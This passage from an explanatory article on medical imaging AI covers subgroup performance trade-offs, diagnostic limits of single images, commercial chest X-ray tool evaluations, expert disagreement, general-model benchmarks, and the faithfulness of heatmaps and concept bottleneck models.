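| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 200 | 600 |
| Ill but cleared | 60 (30%) | 120 (20%) |
| Healthy and cleared | 640 | 280 |
| Share of cleared patients who are ill | 60 of 700, about 9% | 120 of 400, or 30% |

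The model misses a larger share of ill patients in the younger group, yet its "no finding" result is more reliable for that group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found a similar reversal. When disease rates differ between groups, no imperfect model can have the same false-negative rate, false-positive rate and "no finding" reliability for every group.

### Collecting or generating more images

Synthetic images have the same limitation for underrepresented groups as for rare diseases. For example, a generator might darken the skin in existing photographs of melanoma, but the altered images wouldn't show how melanoma differs on dark skin.

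Collecting more images from the group adds new information. In Daneshjou and colleagues' study, further training on selected images narrowed the gap in performance between light and dark skin. Testing also requires enough patients from the group. Measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within three percentage points takes about 380 people with the disease, as calculated earlier. If a group makes up 5% of those with the disease, a hospital that collected cases as they arrived would need about 7,600 cases to include 380 from that group. Recruiting at clinics that treat many of the group's members would be much faster.

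New images still need reliable labels. A biopsy is a more reliable label than a written report because it doesn't depend on how a doctor read the image. But doctors decide who gets a biopsy, so if they overlook early cancers on dark skin, those cancers will be missing from the new collection too. To find them, researchers would have to biopsy some lesions that looked harmless, or follow the patients long enough to see which lesions turned out to be cancer.

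## Conditions that one image cannot settle

A biopsy can settle whether a skin lesion is melanoma, but many illnesses have no such test. Doctors diagnose them by considering the image alongside the patient's history, blood results and earlier scans, whereas most image-reading AI scores each finding from a single image. A clinician may therefore have reason to doubt a model even when it reads the image correctly, because the diagnosis also depends on information the model didn't use.

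### One X-ray, several causes

A single chest X-ray may not show the cause of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly can't supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. Researchers have used written cases of this condition to test how AI advice affects doctors. Three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Pneumonia and fluid from heart failure can both turn parts of the lung white on an X-ray, a pattern that Imaging Technology News calls airspace disease. A flare-up of COPD may barely change the X-ray. The three can also occur together, because a lung infection can worsen both a weak heart and COPD. Doctors need to know which causes are present because they treat pneumonia with antibiotics, heart failure with drugs that remove fluid, and COPD with steroids and inhalers.

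Suppose an X-ray leaves pneumonia and heart failure equally likely and, for simplicity, only one is present. The doctor orders a blood test for BNP, a hormone that a strained heart releases. If a raised level is four times as common in heart failure as in pneumonia, a raised result makes the odds four to one in favor of heart failure, a probability of 80%. An X-ray from last year with the same white areas would instead suggest old scarring.

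A model that detects several findings usually calculates a separate score for each. This suits patients with more than one illness, because one score can rise without another falling. But a score of 0.8 for pneumonia and 0.7 for heart failure doesn't mean pneumonia is the more likely cause unless both scores are well calibrated.

In *How Well Do Generalist CT Foundation Models Differentiate Liver Tumors?*, Yamagishi, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) tested RADAR, a foundation model trained on about 400,000 abdominal CT scans that scores 146 findings. In an earlier study, RADAR had detected findings better than most of 26 radiologists. The new test used scans of 517 patients, each with one of three kinds of liver cancer or a haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels. When the researchers took the highest of RADAR's four tumour scores as its diagnosis, it was right in 54.4% of cases. It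 labelled 129 of the 421 cancers (31%) as haemangiomas.

The researchers then froze the network and trained only a new last layer to choose between the diagnoses. Accuracy rose to 79.9%, and the network labelled only five cancers (1%) as haemangiomas. The network had already extracted much of the information it needed, but its original scores were not designed for comparing diagnoses. The new layer still missed 40% of bile duct cancers. All the patients came from one hospital, and the researchers could not rule out that the network relied on shortcuts.

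A model whose last layer picks one diagnosis can't describe a patient who has respiratory failure from both pneumonia and heart failure. Three possible causes, each present or absent, give eight combinations, and some will be rare in the training data.

### Chest X-ray tools on ordinary patients

Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested four commercial AI tools on chest X-rays from 2,040 consecutive adults at four Danish hospitals. The patients' median age was 72. The tools found 72% to 91% of cases of airspace disease, but according to RSNA's *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-Ray*, only 40% to 50% of their positive results for it were correct. Specificity fell sharply when an X-ray showed several findings:

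| Specificity for | Normal X-ray or one finding | Four or more findings |
|---|---|---|
| Airspace disease | 85–96% | 27–69% |
| Collapsed lung | 99–100% | 96–99% |
| Fluid around the lung | 95–100% | 65–92% |

A tool with a specificity of 27% reports airspace disease in nearly three quarters of the complicated X-rays that don't show it. In one 71-year-old patient, all four tools mistook scarring for airspace disease.

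The tools also missed findings, especially small or vague ones. They detected only 33% to 61% of cases of vague airspace disease, and 9% to 94% of small lung collapses and fluid collections. They detected 81% to 100% of larger findings. Patients with respiratory failure are often old and have several lung problems, so a tool is probably less accurate for them than its average suggests.

The radiologists who wrote the original reports raised fewer false alarms than the AI tools, but they could use the patient's history and earlier scans, while the tools had only the image. The comparison reflects how hospitals would use the tools, but it doesn't show how much of the gap came from poorer reading of the image and how much from missing information.

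In *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues (2026) tested two more recent commercial tools on 1,707 X-rays from 2023 and 2024, again without any clinical details. Overall specificity was high, but both tools had a low positive predictive value for a collapsed lung, a rare finding that CT confirmed only 26 times in the study.

### Subtypes hidden under one label

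A label such as "collapsed lung" covers cases that differ in appearance and in danger. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, showed how an average can hide poor performance on the cases that matter most. They tested a network of CheXNet's design on ChestX-ray14, where, as noted earlier, most patients labelled with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain:

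| Patients with a collapsed lung | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 60% |

The overall AUC of 0.87 hid the weaker result for untreated patients, whose condition can kill them.

Even without relying on a shortcut, a model can fail on a subtype that is rare or hard to see. A network that detected hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90% of the 38 subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up 6% of the total but about a third of those the network missed. They are also the fractures doctors are most likely to want help with.

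Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such subtypes. A radiologist can list them in advance and label them in the test set, which is thorough but slow and misses any subtype that nobody thought of. A radiologist can also look for patterns in the model's errors, which is how the researchers noticed the missing chest drains. Finally, software can group images with similar features and compare error rates between the groups. This worked well for collapsed lungs, where drains appeared in 84% of images in a low-error group and 17% in a high-error group. For abnormal bones and joints, the subtypes the researchers had already found appeared at similar rates in each group.

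*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that checking results by age or sex can't expose a weakness linked to something the hospital never recorded. Grouping images by a network's features can also miss weaknesses, because training tends to make the network discard irrelevant variation, which may include the differences in image quality that cause its errors. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that methods for improving a model's performance on its worst group typically assume that developers can already identify the groups.

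### When experts disagree

Experts can label subtypes only if they agree on what they see. Even doctors who review the whole record may disagree about the cause of a patient's respiratory failure, and this limits the accuracy any model can reach.

Suppose all doctors agree about 80 of 100 patients. For each of the other 20, 60% of doctors would diagnose pneumonia and 40% heart failure. If one randomly chosen doctor supplies the reference standard, a model does best by giving the majority's answer every time. It will then match the reference standard in an average of 92 cases (80 + 12). Reading the images better cannot raise that average, and a score well above it might mean the model had learned one doctor's habits.

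A second doctor would match the first in 80 + 20 × (0.6² + 0.4²) cases, or about 90. So the model could beat the second doctor on this test without being any better at diagnosing the patients.

Researchers often use a panel to reduce the influence of any one opinion. But if three doctors vote independently, the majority will choose pneumonia in only 65% of the disputed cases, and the ceiling rises from 92% to just 93%. Discussion can help more, because one doctor may point out something the others missed, but it also conceals the original disagreement. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues could not calculate how often their radiologists would have differed, because the radiologists judged the X-rays together. Plesner and colleagues had two radiologists label each X-ray independently, with a third to settle disagreements. They also gave the radiologists access to later scans, which can resolve some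 doubts that a vote would not.

Graded labels preserve disagreement among doctors. Each doctor rates how likely pneumonia is, and the average becomes the label. With a label of 0.6, the loss used to train CheXNet (without its weighting) is lowest when the model's score is also 0.6, so training no longer pushes the model towards a confident yes or no on disputed cases. Researchers can then report accuracy separately for clear and disputed cases. The average is still an opinion, though, and includes any mistake that most doctors share.

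A better test can replace opinion in judging what a patient has, but it may reveal that the image did not contain the answer. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues compared each X-ray with a CT scan taken within two weeks, or within two days for conditions that change quickly. Of 3,573 abnormalities on CT, 1,592 (44.6%) were not visible on the X-ray. A perfect reader would have a sensitivity of 100% if only visible abnormalities counted, as in this study, and 55% if all of them did. Many of the hidden abnormalities were unimportant, such as nodules under 6 mm, which the researchers classed as invisible by rule. However, 28.5% of the collections of fluid around the lung were also hidden, as were six of the 26 collapsed lungs, though in all six very little air had leaked around the lung.

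### Alzheimer's disease and oro-facial pain

In Alzheimer's disease, an MRI scan can show that the brain has shrunk, but ageing and other kinds of dementia also shrink it. Doctors therefore rely heavily on memory tests and on how well the person manages everyday life. Al-bakri, Wan Bejuri and colleagues (2025), in *A Feature-Augmented Explainable Artificial Intelligence Model for Diagnosing Alzheimer's Disease*, combined such information with one MRI slice through the middle of the brain. Their model was 99% accurate at classifying people as having Alzheimer's, mild impairment or normal cognition.

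That figure is weak evidence that the model can help with diagnosis. The model's inputs included a dementia severity score, and a doctor who has worked out that score has already done much of the diagnosis. The researchers also surveyed five doctors and reported a "100% trust score", but only one trusted the model fully, and the other four wanted further clarification.

Diagnosing pain in the face or mouth depends even less on the image. The pain can come from a tooth, the jaw joint, a nerve or the sinuses, and its severity may not match anything a scan shows. *Application, performance and limitations of artificial intelligence* (Khanagar, Alfaifi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of AI for such pain, many of which used the patient's history, examination or questionnaires instead of images. In one study, a neural network diagnosed 11 cases more accurately than 12 general dentists,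 and its advantage was in pain that did not come from the teeth.

Eleven cases are too few to establish much, and the reviewers found little external validation in any of the studies. High accuracy could also be misleading. A model that separated jaw disorders from conditions that mimic them was right in 96.6% of cases but had a sensitivity of only 69%. Both figures can be correct only if about 9% of the patients were in the group it was meant to detect.

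### Adding records and earlier scans

An obvious remedy is to give the model the information doctors use. In a typical design, one network turns the image into a list of numbers and another does the same for age, blood results and other clinical data. The simplest way to combine the two lists is to join them end to end and train a final classifier on the result. A more flexible method, attention-based fusion, can weight each source differently for each patient.

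Dash, Bewoor and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable multi-modal deep learning for transparent cancer diagnosis*, used attention-based fusion on 3,842 images from public collections. Their model outperformed both models that used only one kind of data and simple joining of the different kinds. However, the clinical data for the breast MRI scans included tumour grade and hormone receptor status, which doctors normally learn from a biopsy, so a radiologist deciding whether a patient needs a biopsy would not have them.

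Records can also introduce new shortcuts. Doctors order a BNP test when they suspect heart failure, so a model could learn to predict heart failure from the test order, whatever the result. It would seem accurate on old records but would add nothing to the doctor's suspicion. To test whether a combined model is useful, researchers need to give it only what was known when the doctor had to decide, and compare it with a model that uses the records alone.

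Giving the AI earlier scans is easier to justify, because they show what has changed. Plesner said in 2023 that no AI system yet combined the image with both the patient's history and previous scans. By July 2026 at least one did. The developer's own *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that drafts radiology reports from all three. It also states that most radiology foundation models still handle only one type of image, usually the chest X-ray.

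### General models on hard cases

General-purpose AI models can process images, records and questions together, and some doctors and patients use them to interpret scans. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) tested five of these models on 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. Radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%.

Those results were outdated two months later. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported that the new model scored 51% on the same cases through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs at a higher reasoning setting.

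The team's second benchmark, RadLE 2.0, tests 16 models on 200 cases. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists in raw accuracy. On the main measure, which also takes confidence into account, the radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. A model that confidently answered all 200 cases and got 120 right would score 400. If it had answered "I don't know" in 60 of the 80 cases it got wrong, it would have scored 1,000, slightly more than the radiologists.

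Open-weight models and models built for medicine did much worse, often because they attempted nearly every case. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released general-purpose models, which may do better.

Some of the remaining difficulty may come from how the models perceive images. Giving GPT-5 more time to reason made little difference in the first RadLE test. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) found a similar pattern on simple tasks unrelated to medicine. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers from 18 models, and extra reasoning helped much less with these tasks than with text. In *NeuroVLM-Bench* (2026), models were much better at recognising the type of brain scan than at diagnosing the disease, and worst at naming its subtype.

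The original RadLE doesn't test the kind of judgement that respiratory failure requires. It excludes cases that have many possible diagnoses or need laboratory results, so that every case has one clear answer. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) came closer to ordinary practice by giving ten general models the records and scans of real hospital patients. On the 195 cases for which every model returned a diagnosis, the models scored similarly to the ward. But they also had radiologists' written reports, so the result is better evidence that they can weigh findings that radiologists have described than that they can detect those findings in a scan.

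## Heatmaps and whether they show what the model used

The most familiar way to explain an image-reading model's output is a heatmap, also called a saliency map. For example, a radiologist might see a pneumonia score of 0.8 and a red area over the lower left lung. Developers can add most kinds of heatmap to a trained model without retraining it. Fahad and colleagues note that researchers often choose a method called Grad-CAM because its maps are easy to display.

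### How Grad-CAM works

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the feature maps of a CNN's last convolutional layer, which still keep the layout of the image. In CheXNet these are 1,024 maps of 7 by 7. For every position in every map, the computer calculates the gradient, which is how much the score for a finding would change if the number there rose slightly. It then averages the gradients over each map to get a weight for that map:

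α_k = (1/N) · Σ_ij ∂y/∂A_k(i,j)

Here y is the score before its conversion to a number between 0 and 1, A_k(i,j) is the number in row i and column j of map k, and N is the number of positions in a map. The heatmap is the weighted sum of all the maps, with negative values set to zero:

heatmap = ReLU(Σ_k α_k · A_k)

Removing the negative values leaves only the regions that raise the score. Software then enlarges the map to the size of the image. In CheXNet, the map has 49 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels of the image, so the smooth outlines a doctor sees come from the enlargement.

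A small example network has two maps of 2 by 2. Like CheXNet, it averages each map, multiplies the averages by weights (here 2 and −1) and adds the results to get a score. Raising one number in map 1 by 1 raises that map's average by a quarter and the score by 0.5, so α is 0.5 for map 1. The same calculation gives −0.25 for map 2.

```
 map 1     map 2     weighted sum     heatmap
 0  8      4  0       -1  4           0  4
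 0  4      0  4        0  1           0  1
```

The heatmap is brightest at the top right. It no longer shows the negative number at the top left, which was evidence against the finding.

The four numbers in the weighted sum add up to 4, which is also the network's score (2 × 3 − 1 × 2). Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) point out in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that the numbers add up to the score, apart from a constant, in any network that ends this way. The map spreads the score over the image, so it isn't an independent check on whether the score is right.

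### Other ways to make a heatmap

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, a method that changes a baseline, usually a black image, into the patient's image in small steps. The method averages each pixel's gradient over the steps and multiplies it by the difference between that pixel and the baseline. The result measures each pixel's share of the change in the model's score, and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the formula by which the shares add up to the whole change. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 20 to 300 steps give results accurate to within 5%, but that the choice of baseline was still an open question. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets a share of zero, which is a problem for images of a collapsed lung because the leaked air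 around the lung looks black on an X-ray.

LIME divides the image into small regions, blanks out random combinations of them and records the model's score each time. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the score based on which regions were visible. A region's weight measures how much it affects the score in images close to the original. Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 altered copies of each X-ray.

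SHAP estimates each region's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. A region's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that region is added, over every order in which the regions could be added. Suppose a network's score is 0.1 with regions A and B both hidden, 0.5 with only A visible, 0.3 with only B visible and 0.9 with both visible. Adding A raises the score by 0.4 if B is hidden and by 0.6 if B is visible, so A's value is 0.5. The same calculation gives B a value of 0.3. With 50 regions there are more than a quadrillion combinations of hidden and visible regions, so SHAP has to work from a sample.

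Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and measures how far the score falls. The method is easy to understand but slow, because the network has to run again for every patch. It can also miss evidence that appears twice. If both lungs show pneumonia, covering one of them may hardly change the score.

### Plausibility, location and faithfulness

A heatmap is plausible if it looks right to a person. It locates the disease if it matches the area an expert would outline. It is faithful if it highlights the regions that drove the model's output.

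Suppose a network detects collapsed lungs by looking for a chest drain. A heatmap that highlights the drain correctly shows what the network used, though it doesn't locate the disease. If the heatmap instead highlights the edge of the collapsed lung, it looks plausible and marks the right place, but it misleads the doctor about how the network detected the collapse.

Many researchers check only whether an explanation looks plausible. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that five judged their explanations by appearance alone. Seven measured the quality of the explanations on their own data and two on outside data. None tested how the explanations affected the people reading the mammograms.

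### Whether the map depends on the network

If a heatmap shows what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, from last to first. The maps from Grad-CAM and the plain gradient changed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same maps even when every weight was random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM.

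The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted sensible-looking parts of the picture.

After the researchers randomised many layers, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, although its pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. The method multiplies gradients by the image itself, so shapes in the image remain visible in the map. An edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced similar pictures. A radiologist who saw the outline of a lung in such a map might wrongly conclude that the network had detected it.

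These tests used everyday photographs, clothes and handwritten digits, and the choice of images affects the result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test in a modified form, using pictures that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version. Failing the original test is therefore a reason to doubt a method, but it doesn't prove that the method's maps never depend on the network.

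### Whether the map finds the disease

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight heatmap methods on two collections of chest X-rays, one for collapsed lungs and one for pneumonia. They scored each map against radiologists' outlines or boxes. A score of 1 means the map ranked every diseased pixel above every other pixel. For comparison, they averaged all the outlines in the training and validation sets into a single map and used it for every patient. They also trained networks specifically to locate each disease.

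| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Same average map for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which builds on integrated gradients but highlights whole regions, was the only method that did significantly better than the average map. The other seven were no better at showing where the disease was than a map made without using the patient's X-ray.

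XRAI also failed the weight test on both collections. Its maps from a network with fully randomized weights resembled the originals more than maps of two different patients resembled each other. XRAI was the best method at finding the disease but one of the least sensitive to what the network had learned. Grad-CAM passed the test on both collections but was no better than the average map at finding disease. Guided backpropagation also passed, though it had failed in Adebayo and colleagues' study, which used different images and a different standard for passing.

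Arun and colleagues then trained the same network design twice and compared the two sets of maps, on a scale where 1 means identical. For collapsed lungs, the methods scored between 0.18 and 0.64 on this test of repeatability, while two networks trained to outline the disease scored 0.98. Reproducibility, the similarity of maps from two different designs, ranged from 0.17 to 0.49. These low scores mean that a software update could move the highlighted area on a patient's X-ray without changing the diagnosis. They don't prove that the maps are unfaithful, because two networks may reach the same answer from different features.

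*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared heatmaps with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten findings on X-rays from the CheXpert collection to provide the reference standard. Three others, who knew which findings were present, drew their own outlines and marked the most representative point for each finding. The researchers checked how often that point, or the brightest point of a heatmap, fell inside the reference outline. They counted only X-rays on which the network had correctly detected the finding.

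Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its hit rate was on average 29.4% worse than the radiologists'. The gap was widest for findings that were small, irregular or present in several places. Heatmaps could also miss findings that the network detected well. The network recognised tubes and other devices with an AUC of 0.969, yet the heatmap's brightest point fell on the device only 36% of the time. Even a hit may be of little use. In one example, the brightest point was inside the fluid around a lung, but the overlap between the heatmap's marked area and the true area was only 8% of their combined area.

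Saporta and colleagues could not tell whether the heatmap method or the network caused the badly placed heatmaps. If a network detected feeding tubes from other signs of intensive care, a heatmap that accurately showed what it used would highlight those signs instead of the tube.

Later results are similar. In Chapagai and colleagues' test in November 2026, Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on 57.5% of 520 findings for a CNN of CheXNet's design and 38.1% for a vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. The problem is harder in three-dimensional scans, where the map also has to highlight the right slice. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist examined 150 Grad-CAM maps from a CNN. Only 37 highlighted the correct slice, and none pointed to the core of the lesion. The paper was promoting a rival method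 and relied on one radiologist, but with none of the 150 maps pointing to the core, another radiologist would probably have reached a similar result.

### How faithfulness tests can mislead

Researchers have a reference answer for location but not for faithfulness, so they test faithfulness by changing the image. In a deletion test, they hide patches of the image, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest, and track the model's confidence. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly. In an insertion test, they start with an empty image and restore the highest-ranked patches first. Confidence should then rise quickly if the map is faithful.

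Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM's ranking of image regions with the ranking from occlusion, their reference method. Across 2,510 photographs, the correlation between the two was 0.254, where 1 would be full agreement. Grad-CAM did better than three older methods, which scored 0.168 to 0.220, but its correlation is still low for a method that hospitals might present as an explanation of a model's reasoning.

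Improving where a heatmap points doesn't necessarily make it more faithful to what the model used. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues trained a network to classify brain tumours on MRI while also rewarding it for consistent Grad-CAM heatmaps when the image was flipped or cropped (*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, 2026). The share of heatmaps whose brightest point fell on the tumour rose from 27% to 36%. Of three faithfulness scores, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same.

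For tumours of the pituitary gland, the networks were more than 94% accurate, but fewer than 13% of the maps peaked on the tumour. The maps may still have shown what the networks used, because earlier work on this collection of scans had found that a network could identify the tumour type from the rest of the scan.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, examined the tests themselves. They trained a vision transformer to sort breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, and compared seven heatmap methods. In the deletion test, they varied how they hid the patches. The figures below summarise the model's confidence over the whole test, so a lower figure suggests a more faithful map:

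| Order of deletion | Patches painted black | Patches painted white | Patches left out of the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

When the researchers painted patches black, the model's confidence fell about as fast when they chose patches at random as when they followed any of the heatmaps. The black was darker than anything in the real scans, so the model was probably reacting to a strange image, whichever patches were missing. A transformer can also leave patches out of its computation, and when the researchers tested the heatmaps that way, all three methods were clearly better than chance. An ordinary CNN can't leave patches out, because its filters need a number at every position.

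Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of methods depends on the test. The evidence for this is weak for the top two methods, because they differ by less than the margin of error. HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM intended to be more faithful, is a better example, because a researcher would conclude that it was useless after painting patches black but that it worked after leaving the patches out.

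Comparisons between different kinds of map can also mislead. Grad-CAM draws a separate map for each diagnosis, while attention maps, which show how strongly a transformer weighted each patch, are the same for every diagnosis. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three diagnoses, its score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475 (lower is better), behind a simple attention map at 0.407. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore came from targeting a specific diagnosis. The ranking may not carry over to other models, because the study covered one task and its model was right in only 57% of test cases. The flaws in the tests probably affect studies of other models too, since they come from how researchers hide patches and compare maps.

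### Why the right location is not a reason

Even a faithful heatmap that highlights the right area shows only where the evidence was. If a heatmap for pneumonia highlights the lower left lung, the network may have responded to the whiteness of the area, its texture, its edge or a tube that crosses it. A heatmap for heart failure could highlight the same area. A radiologist who doubts the diagnosis has usually seen the white area already and wants to know why the network took it for pneumonia instead of fluid or an old scar. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that integrated gradients does not address how features interact or what logic the network uses.

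Heatmaps are even less informative when a scan is normal, because there is no lesion to highlight. Poolpol and colleagues found that maps for scans without lesions varied widely between methods, and that Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout gave noticeably different maps despite similar faithfulness scores.

A heatmap that highlights a sensible location might still be useful if it suggested that the model was right. Chapagai and colleagues tested this at the hospital that supplied the training data, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the models' positive results were wrong. For each positive result, the researchers measured how strongly the heatmap was concentrated on the chest, then used an AUC to assess how well this measure separated correct results from wrong ones. For the CNN with Grad-CAM, the AUC was 0.48 at the training hospital and 0.49 at Stanford,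 no better than chance. In Hanoi it was 0.62, but the distance between the model's score and its threshold separated the results better there, with an AUC of 0.69.

Adding the heatmap measure to the model's own confidence never meaningfully improved error detection, and it made detection worse for the CNN in Hanoi. At the training hospital, predictions had been wrong slightly more often when the heatmap was more concentrated on the chest, and a rule based on that pattern failed where the pattern was reversed.

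A wrong result often has a plausible heatmap because something in the lung did resemble the disease. When all four commercial tools in the Danish study mistook scarring for airspace disease, a heatmap over the scar would have looked reasonable. But Chapagai and colleagues measured only whether maps concentrated on the chest, so their study doesn't rule out that a radiologist who looked closely at the exact location could catch some errors.

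### What heatmaps are still good for

Developers can use heatmaps to find faults in a model before anyone relies on it. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses in photographs, and it was 82% accurate on a test set that was more balanced by gender. Grad-CAM heatmaps showed that the network was using faces and hair. The researchers checked the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy rose to 90%.

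Heatmaps also helped expose the shortcuts in the COVID-19 detectors. *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes a comparison of 30 melanoma networks in which heatmaps showed that even accurate networks sometimes focused on features irrelevant to the diagnosis.

This use requires less of a heatmap than diagnosis does. A developer can look through hundreds of maps, notice that many highlight the corner of the film, and cover that corner to see whether the scores change. That experiment will show whether the maps were misleading. A doctor with one patient and one map usually can't run such a check.

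A clean-looking heatmap doesn't show that a model is free of shortcuts. A heatmap can reveal that the model relied on a metal marker or a pen mark, but it is much less likely to reveal a shortcut spread over the whole image. For doctors who mainly want to know where the disease is, Arun and colleagues recommend a network trained to outline it. The outline can be checked against an expert's, and it isn't meant to explain a diagnosis.

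## Explanations by concept, similar case, altered image or written report

A heatmap can show where in an image a model found its evidence, but not what the evidence was. Developers have tried to identify the evidence by naming the signs the model used, showing similar past cases, altering the image until the model's answer changes, and having the model write out its findings.

### Signs first, then the diagnosis

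A concept bottleneck model predicts named signs from the image, then predicts the diagnosis from those signs alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write this as two functions:

ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the image, g is a network with one output for each sign, ĉ is the list of predicted signs, and f is a smaller network that turns the list into a diagnosis, ŷ. The network f receives only the sign scores, not the image.

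Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays. Their model scored ten signs of osteoarthritis, including bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and combined the scores into a severity grade from 0 to 3. Training it required radiologists' labels for every sign as well as for the grade.

A doctor can correct such a model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact, she can change that score and f will recalculate the grade. In a simulation, correcting two signs reduced the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. But the simulation took its corrections from radiologists' recorded labels, and a doctor working with the model would sometimes make a wrong correction.

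The knee is also a favourable example, because radiologists use these same signs to assign the grade. A bottleneck would do worse on a disease that appears partly as a texture nobody has named, because f would never receive that information.

### Information hidden in the scores

The sign scores can carry more information than their names suggest, a problem known as leakage. Suppose a knee model gives bone spurs a score of 0.95 when the arthritis is severe and 0.85 when it is mild. A doctor would read both as "spur present", but f can use the difference to predict the grade. If she corrected 0.85 to 1, she would unknowingly push f towards predicting severe arthritis.

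*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) explains that when scores leak, a doctor can't treat them as the probability that a sign is present. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) says leakage is also hard to detect because it doesn't make the model less accurate. Koh and colleagues found a related problem in a model they trained that gave the signs too little weight compared with the grade. Replacing its sign scores with the correct values made its grades slightly worse.

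A model's score for a sign can also carry other information from the image, which is called leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to round each score to yes or no before the model uses it to make a diagnosis. This reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. Other designs deliberately use extra information from the image to make the diagnosis, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that removing it can make them much less accurate. The diagnosis in such a model may have little to do with the listed signs.

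A low leakage score doesn't guarantee a good explanation either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage, the extra information about the answer that concept scores carry, in four designs. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.0523 and a design called ECBM scored 0.0017, but ECBM scored lower because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

### Looking for concepts in an ordinary network

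Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, looks for concepts that a network was not trained to use. A researcher collects images with and without bone spurs, runs them through the network, and fits a simple classifier that separates the two sets using the numbers in one layer. The classifier gives a direction in that layer for "more bone spur". For each X-ray with severe arthritis, the researcher then calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for severe arthritis. If it would for 160 of 200 X-rays, the TCAV score is 0.8.

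TCAV needs no retraining and only a modest set of labelled examples, but its score describes a whole class of images and doesn't explain one patient's result. The network may also not represent the concept clearly. When Koh and colleagues used simple classifiers to look for the ten knee signs in an ordinary network, the typical error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models. They add that it is unclear how to change one concept inside an ordinary network without affecting others, so a doctor can't correct a sign as she can in a bottleneck model.

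### Similar cases

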